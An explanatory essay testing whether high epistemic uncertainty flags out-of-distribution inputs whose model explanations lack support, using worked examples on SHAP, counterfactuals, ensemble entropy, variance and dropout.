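# Does high epistemic uncertainty identify out-of-distribution inputs whose explanations are unsupported?

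## The claim and the concepts it uses

Explainable AI (XAI) research tries to account for why a machine learning model made a particular prediction. Its most widely used methods take a trained model and a single input, and return something a person can read, such as a ranking of the input's features or a heat map over a photograph. They return an explanation for any input, including inputs that look nothing like the model's training data. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes catching those cases by measuring how much of a prediction's uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and withholding the explanation when that amount is high.

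A classifier that has learned to tell cats from dogs can only output "cat" or "dog", so it will give one of those labels to a photograph of an airplane. A saliency map of that prediction (a picture in which brighter pixels mattered more to the output) will still highlight something, perhaps the edge of a wing. The airplane example comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which adds that the classifier may even be confident if the airplane contains features that separate cats from dogs.

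The map may help an engineer find faults in the classifier, since those pixels may well be the ones that pushed the score towards "dog". The same map is no use to someone who wants reasons to think the picture shows a dog, because there are none.

### Two kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its part in a prediction. SHAP, which is based on game theory, scores a feature by the average change in the model's expected output when that feature's value becomes known, weighted over all subsets of other features that could already be known. LIME makes thousands of slightly altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Gradient saliency takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel and shows the size of that derivative as brightness.

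A counterfactual explanation shows a similar input which would have received a different prediction. The usual example is a loan: with an income 10% higher, the bank's model would have approved it. Many methods invent the similar input. Zhu and colleagues instead look for a real one, the nearest training example whose label differs from the prediction:

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{(x',\,y') \in D_{\text{train}},\; y' \neq h(x)} \lVert x - x' \rVert_2$$

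Here $h(x)$ is the model's prediction for the input $x$, and the double bars denote straight-line distance. For the airplane, where $h(x)$ is "dog", the formula returns the training photograph of a cat whose pixel values are closest to the airplane's. It always returns a photograph as long as the training set contains at least one cat.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the standard distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with a coin toss and a Swahili word. A person might give even odds that the coin will land heads rather than tails, and also that "kichwa" means "head" rather than "tail". Nothing can settle how the coin will land before it is tossed, so that uncertainty is aleatoric. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or from overlap between classes, and more data of the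 same kind cannot remove it. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic, because it comes from missing knowledge, which a dictionary would supply. In machine learning, the missing knowledge is about the right model, and more data could reduce the uncertainty.

In a classifier, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are high in different regions of the input space. *Explainability through Uncertainty* (Thuy and Benoit, 2024) illustrates this with training examples of two classes, shown as crosses and circles on a plane. Aleatoric uncertainty is high for a new point where crosses and circles mix, and the classes would still overlap there if more examples were collected. Epistemic uncertainty is high where there are no training examples nearby, and a few dozen labelled examples in that area would probably reduce it.

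Researchers define epistemic uncertainty in different ways, and only some definitions measure how far an input is from the training data. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show how far the definitions diverge with an example in which only two models remain plausible for an input after training. One model gives the positive class a probability of 0 and the other gives it a probability of 1. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between plausible models would say it is at its maximum. Those who count the plausible models would say it is close to zero, since only two are left. Those who measure distance from the training data would first need to know how many training examples lie near the input. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes part of the confusion to the use of two terms for many more than two concepts.

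If epistemic uncertainty means distance from the data, it rises where data are missing more or less by definition, though someone still has to choose a distance measure that puts airplanes far from dogs. If it means disagreement, we need experiments to check whether it rises there.

### Out of distribution, or just poorly covered

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Li and colleagues describe two ways this happens. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but their correct labels are still among the known classes. For example, a cartoon cat is still a cat, and a typed 7 is still a 7 even if the model was trained on handwritten digits. Under semantic shift, the inputs belong to classes the model was not trained on, as with the airplane, so every label it can assign is wrong.

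A poorly covered input, unlike an out-of-distribution one, comes from the training distribution, but from a region where the training set has few examples. A hairless cat photographed from behind might be one. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish outlier detection from out-of-distribution detection, because an outlier may come from a low-density region of the training distribution and does not necessarily indicate a distribution shift.

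An out-of-distribution input can have many training examples near it, and an in-distribution input can have few or none. Suppose the training set is 500 numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a new source produces numbers from a curve of the same width centred on 2. (Li and colleagues use the same pair of curves for a related point.) A value of 0.5 from the new source is out of distribution, yet it has many training examples on either side. A value of 3 from the old source is in distribution, but only about one draw in 740 is higher, and roughly half of all training sets of this size would contain nothing above it. An uncertainty score that depends only on the model and the input is the same for 0.5 whichever source produced it, so it can't perfectly detect where an input came from.

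### What makes an explanation good or bad

Here, support means training examples near an input that give grounds for the prediction and for its explanation. Support is a property of the data. The other three properties concern the explanation itself, and researchers have methods of varying quality for measuring them.

Stability is how little an explanation changes under a slight change of the input. Zhu and colleagues measure its opposite with a ratio:

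$$L(x) = \max_{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_2}{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of feature scores for $x$, and $x'$ ranges over inputs within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. If changing the input by 0.1 moves the scores by 0.5, the ratio is 5; if it moves them by 0.01, the ratio is 0.1. $L(x)$ is the largest ratio in the neighbourhood, so a high value means an unstable explanation. Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Uncertainty in XAI*, call this property robustness and use "stability" for agreement between repeated runs on an identical input. They add the condition that the model itself must be robust. If the model's behaviour changes between two nearby inputs, a good explanation should change too.

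Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model used, and plausibility is how well it agrees with what people mark as important. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome in this case. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

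That leaves indirect tests. A common one erases the highest-scoring features and checks whether the prediction changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that such tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can vary across tasks and models. It also notes that how to validate these tests remains an open problem.

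Suppose a classifier trained without airplanes labels a photograph of one "dog", and the saliency map highlights the wing. If blanking out the highlighted pixels makes the "dog" score collapse, the map passes a faithfulness test. If the map barely changes when the photograph's brightness shifts a little, it is also stable. It could even look plausible if the highlighted patch resembled an ear. But the training set still contains no airplanes, so the map has no more support than before.

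### The claim and where it came from

Zhu and colleagues hold that a prediction has high epistemic uncertainty either because the model lacks training or because the input is out-of-distribution. They conclude that the well-known methods cannot reliably explain such a prediction, and that the uncertainty becomes the explanation instead. They word this explanation for the user as "This prediction has been made because the model lacks training". They also argue that explanations for out-of-distribution inputs "lack support and meaning".

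They reason that a model is a compact summary of the part of the population that the training data represent. XAI methods explain the model, so their output is relevant where data support that summary and may be irrelevant elsewhere.

The replacement sentence is a slightly odd explanation. It gives a reason not to rely on the prediction, but it doesn't explain why the model output "dog" rather than "cat", which the saliency map was supposed to do. It works better as a warning than as an account of the model's behaviour, and a warning may be what the user needs.

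*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed presenting uncertainty to people as a way of being open about a model. Thuy and Benoit credit Bai and colleagues (2021) with first listing uncertainty estimation as a separate category of XAI, alongside categories such as attribution methods. They justify this classification by arguing that epistemic uncertainty lets a model's output amount to "I do not know", at which point a human expert can step in. Their system hands the prediction to the expert. Zhu and colleagues extended the idea to explanations, which also requires uncertainty to track the quality of the explanation as well as the quality of the answer.

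In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) name that work as the closest to their own and turn part of it into a testable hypothesis that explanations are unstable and unfaithful where epistemic uncertainty is high. They reason that the model's decision boundary is poorly defined in such regions. The input doesn't have to be out of distribution, so the hypothesis could apply to a hairless cat as well as to an airplane. It also fits Jacovi and Goldberg's suggestion that researchers grade a method's faithfulness region by region instead of asking whether it is faithful everywhere. Epistemic uncertainty is one possible way to define those regions.

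*Concerning Uncertainty* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 46 papers, reports no consensus on what counts as an uncertainty-aware explanation. It distinguishes work that offers uncertainty itself as the explanatory signal, work that uses it to qualify or constrain ordinary explanations, and work that uses it to assess how reliable explanations are. The proposal by Zhu and colleagues draws on all three uses, which is part of why it helps to examine its components separately.

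### Four links that can fail separately

For high epistemic uncertainty to identify out-of-distribution inputs whose explanations are unsupported, four things have to hold:

1. Missing training data removes the support for an explanation.
2. Missing training data raises the measured epistemic uncertainty.
3. Explanations get worse as the measured uncertainty rises.
4. The inputs with high uncertainty are in fact out of distribution.

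Whether missing data leaves an explanation unsupported depends partly on what the explanation is for. The engineer and the person who wants to know what is in the photograph can agree on every fact about the airplane but disagree about whether the map still serves a purpose, so experiments alone won't settle the question.

At least when epistemic uncertainty is defined as disagreement between models, whether missing data raises it has to be tested by experiment. Imagine ten classifiers trained on the same cats and dogs. They may all have learned the same cue, such as a long horizontal body, and so all label the airplane "dog". Because they agree, the measured epistemic uncertainty is low and the user is shown the map. This case doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues' statement that high uncertainty indicates missing data. But a rule meant to catch unsupported explanations also needs missing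 data to produce high uncertainty.

The link between uncertainty and worse explanations depends on what "worse" means, because stability could fall when faithfulness does not, or the reverse. It also depends on which inputs the researchers tested. A correlation across ordinary photographs of cats and dogs is evidence about rare cats, but applying it to airplanes requires a separate argument.

Most of the flagged inputs can be in distribution even when the other parts of the claim hold. Suppose a model trained on cats and dogs receives 1,000 ordinary photographs of them and 10 of airplanes, and the uncertainty threshold flags 9 of the airplanes along with 50 of the cats and dogs, mostly odd angles and unusual breeds. The threshold catches nearly every airplane, but only 9 of the 59 flagged pictures, about 15%, are out of distribution. That might satisfy someone who only wants to withhold bad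 explanations, provided the maps for the 50 cats and dogs were bad too, but someone who took every flagged input to be foreign to the training data would be wrong about five times out of six.

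## Why an explanation may lack support far from the training data

Zhu and colleagues argue that because a model summarises its training data, its explanations may be irrelevant where data are missing. They leave out the connecting step, which is that training doesn't settle what the model should output where there were no examples. The output there depends on the architecture and on chance, such as the random initial weights. An explanation of that output therefore describes behaviour that has no basis in the training examples.

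Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrate this step with BERT, a pretrained language model, trained on a sentiment dictionary to label single words as positive or negative. A common way to measure a word's importance is to replace it with a placeholder token and see how far the model's score falls. The dictionary does not contain the placeholder, so the training labels never determined its score. Say "wonderful" scores 0.95, and the placeholder scores 0.5 after training with one random seed and 0.8 after training with another. The importance of "wonderful" is then 0.45 with the first seed and 0.15 with the second.

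However, chance alone rarely determines how a model behaves far from its training data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives the example of a model whose training images show cows mostly on grass, and which labels a cow in a desert "camel". The training data caused that mistake, and a saliency map that highlighted the sand would be quite informative. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained hundreds of small Transformers on artificial tasks where several rules give perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs but diverge on unfamiliar ones. Although the training data didn't determine which rule each model would follow on unfamiliar inputs, attention patterns on the ordinary inputs were enough to predict it.

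So the argument needs a weaker middle step, which is also easier to defend. Far from the training data, the training examples do not determine what the model will do, and models that fit them equally well can behave differently.

### What "unsupported" can mean

People may call an explanation unsupported for any of four reasons. The simplest is that the input being explained lacks nearby training examples.

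Someone might also object that an equally accurate model would have given a different explanation. Researchers call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, a term from the statistician Leo Breiman. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses "decision-basis multiplicity" for when such models give an input the same label based on different features.

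The explanation may also be unstable, or the user may not be able to interpret it. Zhu and colleagues show the counterfactual for the most uncertain image in a set of handwritten digits and judge that it gives the user no meaningful insight, regardless of what the model predicted. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) treats unsatisfactory explanations as a separate problem from uncertain predictions and notes that existing methods for rejecting predictions ignore the quality of the explanation.

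An explanation can deserve one of these complaints and escape the others, as a very small example shows.

### Two models that agree

Suppose a machine has two sensors, with readings $x_1$ and $x_2$. In the training data, the two readings were always equal and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct output was their shared value. Model A outputs $x_1$ and model B outputs $x_2$, so both are right on every training example.

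To explain a prediction with Shapley values, we compare the input with a baseline, here the average training example (0.5, 0.5). Each feature's score is the change in output when that feature switches from its baseline value to its actual value, averaged over the two orders in which the switches can happen. For $x_1$ this gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x_1, 0.5) - f(0.5, 0.5)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x_1, x_2) - f(0.5, x_2)\big]$$

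For model A at (0.8, 0.8), both brackets equal 0.3, so $x_1$ scores 0.3. Switching $x_2$ never changes A's output, so $x_2$ scores 0. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

| Input | A predicts | B predicts | A's scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ | B's scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ | Training examples nearby? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3, 0 | 0, 0.3 | Yes |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0, −0.5 | No |
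| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 2.5, 0 | 0, 2.5 | No |

At (1, 0), one sensor has presumably failed. The models make different predictions, and their explanations attribute these to different sensors, so anyone who compared the models would notice that something was wrong.

At (0.8, 0.8), many training examples are nearby and the models agree, but one explanation attributes the prediction entirely to the first sensor and the other entirely to the second. The models also agree at (3, 3), although no reading in training went above 1. If the machine behaves differently at three times its usual maximum, both predictions could be badly wrong. Models can therefore agree on a prediction even when more than one explanation is possible or the data don't cover the input.

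Measuring stability doesn't reveal the missing data either. A's score for $x_1$ is always $x_1 - 0.5$, so it changes exactly as fast as the reading. The instability ratio that Zhu and colleagues use is therefore 1 for both models at all three inputs.

The same thing can happen with trained networks. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) computed an optimal policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) for an environment, then trained networks from different random seeds on the policy's choices in every state. Using formal verification, they identified networks that behaved identically in the environment but ranked the features differently by gradient saliency. Missing states can't be the reason, because the training set included all of them. But the states consist of whole numbers and a gradient measures the effect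 of a tiny change, so even these saliency scores depend on how a network behaves between the states it trained on.

### Unnatural queries behind ordinary explanations

A and B get different explanations at (0.8, 0.8) for a similar reason. The formula evaluates each model at (0.8, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8), where the sensors disagree, which never happened in training. At (0.8, 0.5), model A outputs 0.8 and model B outputs 0.5. The explanations differ entirely because of these two queries. A rejection rule that compared the models only at (0.8, 0.8) would find no disagreement and accept both explanations.

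SHAP, LIME and methods that mask parts of an input all make queries of this kind, even when the input itself is ordinary. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, note that when such methods shuffle the columns of a table, they can create rows describing retired children or people who finished high school before they were born. The model then has to extrapolate to these rows.

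*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical image classifier that tends to label anything with many random black pixels "dog". An explanation method that blacks out pixels would then distort the explanation of a normal photograph of a dog. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) shows a medical example where masking unimportant regions pushes the prediction towards "healthy" even though the tumour is still visible.

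Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often this leads to wrong explanations, using artificial data with known right answers. They generated sets of 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An outlier detector reached 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation of an outlier should score those five features highest. Standard Shapley values were wrong for about a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Shapley values computed only from realistic queries were wrong far less often.

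Frye and colleagues' test on census data is harder to interpret. They trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made identical predictions on 98.5% of the data, but the standard Shapley score for sex was zero in the second. Frye and colleagues see this as hidden dependence. The score could also be correct, if the second network doesn't use the column for sex and gets much the same information from other columns.

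They solve this by filling in unknown features only with values that fit the known ones. Once $x_1$ is known to be 0.8, $x_2$ must be 0.8 too, so either reading alone raises the expected output to 0.8. The 0.3 is split evenly, 0.15 to each sensor, whichever model we explain. In general, any two models that agree on the data get the same explanation.

But this gives 0.15 to a sensor that model A ignores. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use nearly the same example to argue that the solution is a mistake. They treat the inputs as causes of the output, so they measure an input's effect by setting its value directly and leaving the other inputs at their usual distribution, even if the combinations are unnatural.

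Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, try to combine the two approaches. Their method, ManifoldShap, sets features by hand but averages only over queries that fall inside a chosen region $Z$, usually the region where the data lie:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in Z\big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of known features, and "do" means that someone sets their values directly. The compromise works less well the more strongly the features depend on each other. If $Z$ is a thin band around the line $x_1 = x_2$, nearly all the queries that distinguish A from B fall outside it, and the scores return to roughly 0.15 each.

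Hase and colleagues change the model instead of the explainer. They add to every training batch a copy of each example with most of its words removed, so that the model has trained on inputs with missing words before anyone explains its predictions. Across six text datasets, this training lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average. It made the models much more robust to missing words, though Hase and colleagues don't guarantee that it removes all influence of the random seed.

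### Counterfactuals and their connection to the data

A counterfactual explanation can also lack support, because many methods look for the nearest input with a different predicted label without checking whether it resembles any real example. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) describe a physician who receives a counterfactual that doesn't correspond to any existing medical case, which they call useless, if not very dangerous.

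They propose that a counterfactual $e$ is justified if a path connects it to a correctly classified training example $a$ without crossing the model's decision boundary. In symbols, there must be a continuous path $p$ with

$$p(0) = a, \qquad p(1) = e, \qquad f(p(t)) = f(e) \ \text{ for all } t \in [0, 1]$$

Suppose a bank's model refuses loans throughout some range of incomes and debts, except in one small pocket that contains no real borrower. A counterfactual explanation might advise a refused applicant to move into that pocket. Doing so would change the decision, but only because of a quirk of the model. The explanation is unjustified because every path from the pocket to a borrower whom the model correctly approved passes through refusals.

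To find such pockets, Laugel and colleagues sampled points around each test input, out to the nearest correctly classified training example from the other class. They then linked nearby points with the same predicted label and checked which groups connected to a training example. Across four datasets, one of them tested with two classifiers, between 29% and 81% of the test inputs had unjustified counterfactuals nearby.

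The pockets of unjustified counterfactuals were often small. On the iris flower data, 41% of inputs had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby, but on average these made up only 0.05% of the nearby counterfactuals. On data about criminal reoffending, the average was 26.6%. Laugel and colleagues also tried three existing methods on the riskiest inputs, where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. The methods returned unjustified counterfactuals less often than the sampling might suggest. On the reoffending data, 94% to 98% of their results were justified, though the figure fell to 63% in the worst case.

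A justified counterfactual can still be far from any training data. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression never produces unjustified counterfactuals. Its decision boundary is straight, so each class forms a single connected region that extends without limit, and a point a thousand units from the nearest training example still counts as justified.

The definition also tests only the counterfactual, not the input being explained. Zhu and colleagues return a real training example as the counterfactual, which is automatically justified if the model classifies it correctly. For the photograph of an airplane, the photograph of a cat passes the test, but that doesn't make it a better explanation of why the model labels the airplane "dog".

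In *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, Schut, Costabello and colleagues (2021) also focus on the counterfactual. They search for counterfactuals with low epistemic uncertainty, which they expect to be more likely under the training distribution and so more realistic. This should help avoid suggestions such as a one-bedroom house with six bathrooms, but it doesn't help when the original house is unlike any in the training data.

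### The case for explaining strange predictions anyway

An attribution can accurately describe what a model did with a strange input. At (3, 3), model A outputs 3 because $x_1$ is 3, and it is important for an engineer to know that the model ignores the second sensor. Hase and colleagues partly agree, writing that if replacing some words makes a particular model less confident, there is no ambiguity about the cause. But they object that people expect the explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and it may reflect the random seed instead.

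Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right kind of attribution depends on its purpose. For a model that predicts loan default, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when the Shapley values were computed with unrealistic inputs allowed than when they were based on realistic ones. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the first kind of score equals the change in the prediction when the feature is set to its average.

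The other test used a simulated drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes. The realistic queries recovered more of those 40 genes because they spread credit among genes that vary together. A biologist cares more about the genes than about one particular model, but a rejected applicant or an engineer looking for faults needs to know about the model that made the decision.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) takes a stricter view, calling a model's behaviour on unnatural inputs "extrapolation, not interpretation". But an engineer may want to examine that extrapolation. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses attributions for shifted data, and finds that changes in them can reveal more about how a shift affects a model than changes in the inputs or predictions do. It is not yet known whether this works for images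 or text, and the method can't predict how far accuracy will fall. Still, a rejection rule that discarded these attributions would remove some of the most useful data for this kind of monitoring.

The argument also assumes that the explanation method still works on the out-of-distribution input. Some newer methods, unlike gradients, have to be trained. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, learns from data how to break a network's internal activity into readable features. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) cites reports that such features do worse than simpler baselines on tasks with out-of-distribution data.

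A faithful attribution is also of little use for debugging if people can't see from it that anything is wrong. To test this, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) compared the attribution maps that different models produced for the same small pictures of clothing. One model was trained on clothing, and the others on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on the large ImageNet photo collection.

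The maps often looked alike. For plain gradients, the maps from the clothing and digit models had a visual similarity of 0.70, where 1 means identical, but their pixel rankings had a correlation of only 0.001. A few of the 15 methods had higher correlations, up to 0.51. The experiment did not test whether each map was accurate for its own model, so each may have been. But someone looking at a map from the digit model might not realize that the model had not been trained on clothing.

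Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs, the predicted breeds and the attribution maps, and rated whether the model was ready for customers. When the dogs belonged to breeds that were missing from the training data, participants rejected the model because the predicted breeds were wrong, and the maps had little influence on their decision. Adebayo and colleagues caution that this may be specific to tasks where people can check the labels themselves. It is unclear how people would judge a model that labels images they can't read, such as medical images.

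The maps were better at revealing another fault, a model's reliance on backgrounds. Adebayo and colleagues trained a model on images where birds always appeared against sky and dogs in front of bamboo, and the maps correctly highlighted the backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the highlighting was not where they expected it, although some still recommended the model.

### What survives of "support" and "meaning"

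Zhu and colleagues' claim that explanations of out-of-distribution inputs "lack support" holds up fairly well. If no training example resembles the input, nothing in the data justifies the prediction, and a better explanation method can't change that. Some formal definitions exclude such inputs. ManifoldShap requires the explained input to lie inside $Z$, and *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) defines attribution only for inputs from the data distribution. Under these definitions, the airplane has no attribution.

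But some explanations have more support than others. The explanation for an out-of-distribution input such as the typed 7 may have more than the explanation for the hairless cat photographed from behind. Zhu and colleagues say more cautiously that explanations "might be irrelevant" where data are lacking, which fits these cases better.

Their claim that the explanations lack meaning is true only for some purposes, since the engineer can still use the airplane's map. A hospital could withhold the explanation of an unusual scan from the physician but log it for the engineers.

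## How epistemic uncertainty is measured, and whether it rises away from the data

To withhold unsupported explanations automatically, a system needs a measure that is high where training examples are missing, and researchers usually expect epistemic uncertainty to be one. Schut and colleagues, for example, write that a Bayesian classifier, which averages over many plausible models, becomes more uncertain further from the training data.

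Whether epistemic uncertainty rises away from the training data depends on the formula used to measure it. *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) separates distributional methods, which produce a spread of possible predictions, from deterministic methods, which compute one score directly from the input. In the work on explanations, the distributional methods measure disagreement between models, and the deterministic methods measure distance from the training data.

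### Entropy of an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. Zhu and colleagues use the trees of a random forest. Each of the $K$ members receives the input and returns a probability for every class. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. With two classes, it is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for even odds. The epistemic uncertainty is a difference between two entropies:

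$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y), \qquad \mathrm{EU}_{\text{ens}}(x) = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

The entropy of the averaged prediction counts as total uncertainty, and the average entropy of the members' own predictions counts as aleatoric. The remainder is above zero only if the members disagree. Here are three cases with two members and two classes:

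| Members' probabilities of "dog" | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0 |

If two ensemble members both predict 0.5, the picture may really be ambiguous between the two animals, or neither member may have learned anything about such pictures. The formula counts the uncertainty as aleatoric in both cases. If both members predict 0.99, the picture could be an ordinary dog or the airplane. The formula gives an epistemic uncertainty of 0 for either picture because it has no term for the training data.

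Schut and colleagues use total uncertainty, without isolating the epistemic part, because they want counterfactuals with both low epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty. That suits their purpose, but a rejection rule based on the total could not distinguish the first row of the table from the second.

Epistemic uncertainty is also well below its maximum under complete ignorance, when the plausible models cover every probability from 0 to 1 equally. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) calculates about 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits, for this case. The maximum is 1 bit, which occurs when half the models output 0 and half output 1. An ensemble of two members that output 0.9 and 0.1 scores nearly twice as high as one whose outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

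### Variance across members

Mikriukov and colleagues measure disagreement with the variance of the members' probabilities for a class $k$:

$$\mathrm{EU}_{\text{var}}(x) = \mathrm{Var}_m\big[f_m(y = k \mid x)\big]$$

If two ensemble members predict 0.9 and 0.1, their predictions have a variance of 0.16, and if they agree, the variance is 0. For random forests, Mikriukov and colleagues take the variance over 100 trees. For logistic regression, they train 20 models on different random resamples of the data. Gradient-boosted trees have no such estimate that is quick to compute, so they train a separate random forest as a stand-in. The uncertainty is then high where the forest's trees disagree, which may not be where the boosted model is poorly determined.

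Variance mixes in aleatoric uncertainty when each tree outputs only 0 or 1. If a share $p$ of the trees outputs 1, the mean is $p$. The mean of the squares is also $p$, because 0 and 1 don't change when squared. The variance is therefore

$$p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

which peaks at 0.25 when the trees split evenly. Trees behave this way if they keep splitting the data until each leaf, or final group, contains only one class. Consider a region where cats and dogs look alike and half of the many training examples are dogs. Each tree has trained on a different random sample, and it outputs the label of whichever example happens to share a leaf with the new input. About half the trees output "dog", and thousands of extra examples wouldn't change that. The entropy formula has the same problem. Each tree's own entropy is 0, so the whole bit of uncertainty counts as epistemic.

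Mikriukov and colleagues limit their trees to a depth of 15, but that still allows up to 32,768 leaves, more than the 9,527 examples in their largest tabular training set. On their wine data, the forest's average variance was 0.083, a third of the maximum, even though the test wines came from the same dataset as the training wines. The task was to use chemical measurements to separate wines with quality scores of 5 or lower from those with 6 or higher. Wines near that cutoff probably have overlapping measurements, so some of this variance is likely to be aleatoric.

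On the same wines, a neural network had an average variance of 0.023. Logistic regression had an average variance of 0.0004, about 200 times lower than the forest's. A threshold chosen for one model therefore does not work for another.

A forest's variance also stops changing once an input is far enough from the training data. A decision tree compares features with thresholds learned from that data. If its highest threshold for income is $200,000, it gives the same output for an income of $201,000 as for one of $20 million, with the other features unchanged. Once income exceeds the highest threshold in every tree, raising it further changes neither the forest's prediction nor the disagreement among its trees, so trees that agree at the edge of the data also agree beyond it.

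Unusual combinations of ordinary values are easier for a forest to detect. In the earlier example of two sensors whose readings always matched, some trees would have split on one sensor and some on the other, so their predictions would differ if one sensor failed.

In logistic regression, measured epistemic uncertainty can shrink as inputs move away from the data, rather than level off. Suppose two resampled models have slopes of 1 and 1.5 and no intercept. At $x = 1$ they give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.82, with a variance of about 0.002. At $x = 10$ both probabilities are above 0.9999, and the variance is less than a billionth. The models' scores are further apart at $x = 10$, but converting them to probabilities brings both close to 1.

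Monte Carlo dropout gets its disagreement from a single neural network. Dropout switches off random units during training, and this method keeps doing so at prediction time. Mikriukov and colleagues run each input through the network 50 times with a 30% chance of switching off each hidden unit, then take the variance. The size of that variance depends directly on the dropout rate $q$. If dropout applies only to the last hidden layer, with activations $h_i$ and output weights $w_i$, the variance of the score before its conversion to a probability is

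$$\mathrm{Var}[\text{score}] = \frac{q}{1-q}\sum_i (w_i h_i)^2$$

Under the usual scaling, which keeps the average score the same, lowering the dropout rate from 0.3 to 0.001 cuts this variance by a factor of more than 400 if the weights stay fixed. *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues, 2026) uses a rate of 0.001 for a network that predicts fluid flow, because that rate didn't noticeably reduce the network's accuracy. This is a good reason for the choice, but it is unrelated to how much data is missing.

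Variance and entropy can rank two inputs in opposite orders. If two members predict 0.44 and 0.56 for one input, the variance is 0.0036 and the epistemic entropy is 0.010 bits. If they predict 0.89 and 0.99 for another, the variance is lower, at 0.0025, but the epistemic entropy is higher, at 0.037 bits. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* attributes this to the curvature of the logarithmic loss, which gives the same spread more weight near 0 and 1.

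### Why neural networks can be confident far from the data

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If an input moves away from the training data in a straight line, then beyond some distance no unit switches on or off, so the class scores change at a constant rate. The gap between the highest score and the others usually keeps growing, which pushes the highest probability towards 1. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a gap of 20 gives more than 0.99999999.

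Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that, under mild conditions, this happens in almost every direction if inputs can be arbitrarily large. Pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far a photograph can be from the training data. Numbers in a table may have no such limit, and an income entered in cents instead of dollars could be far outside the training range.

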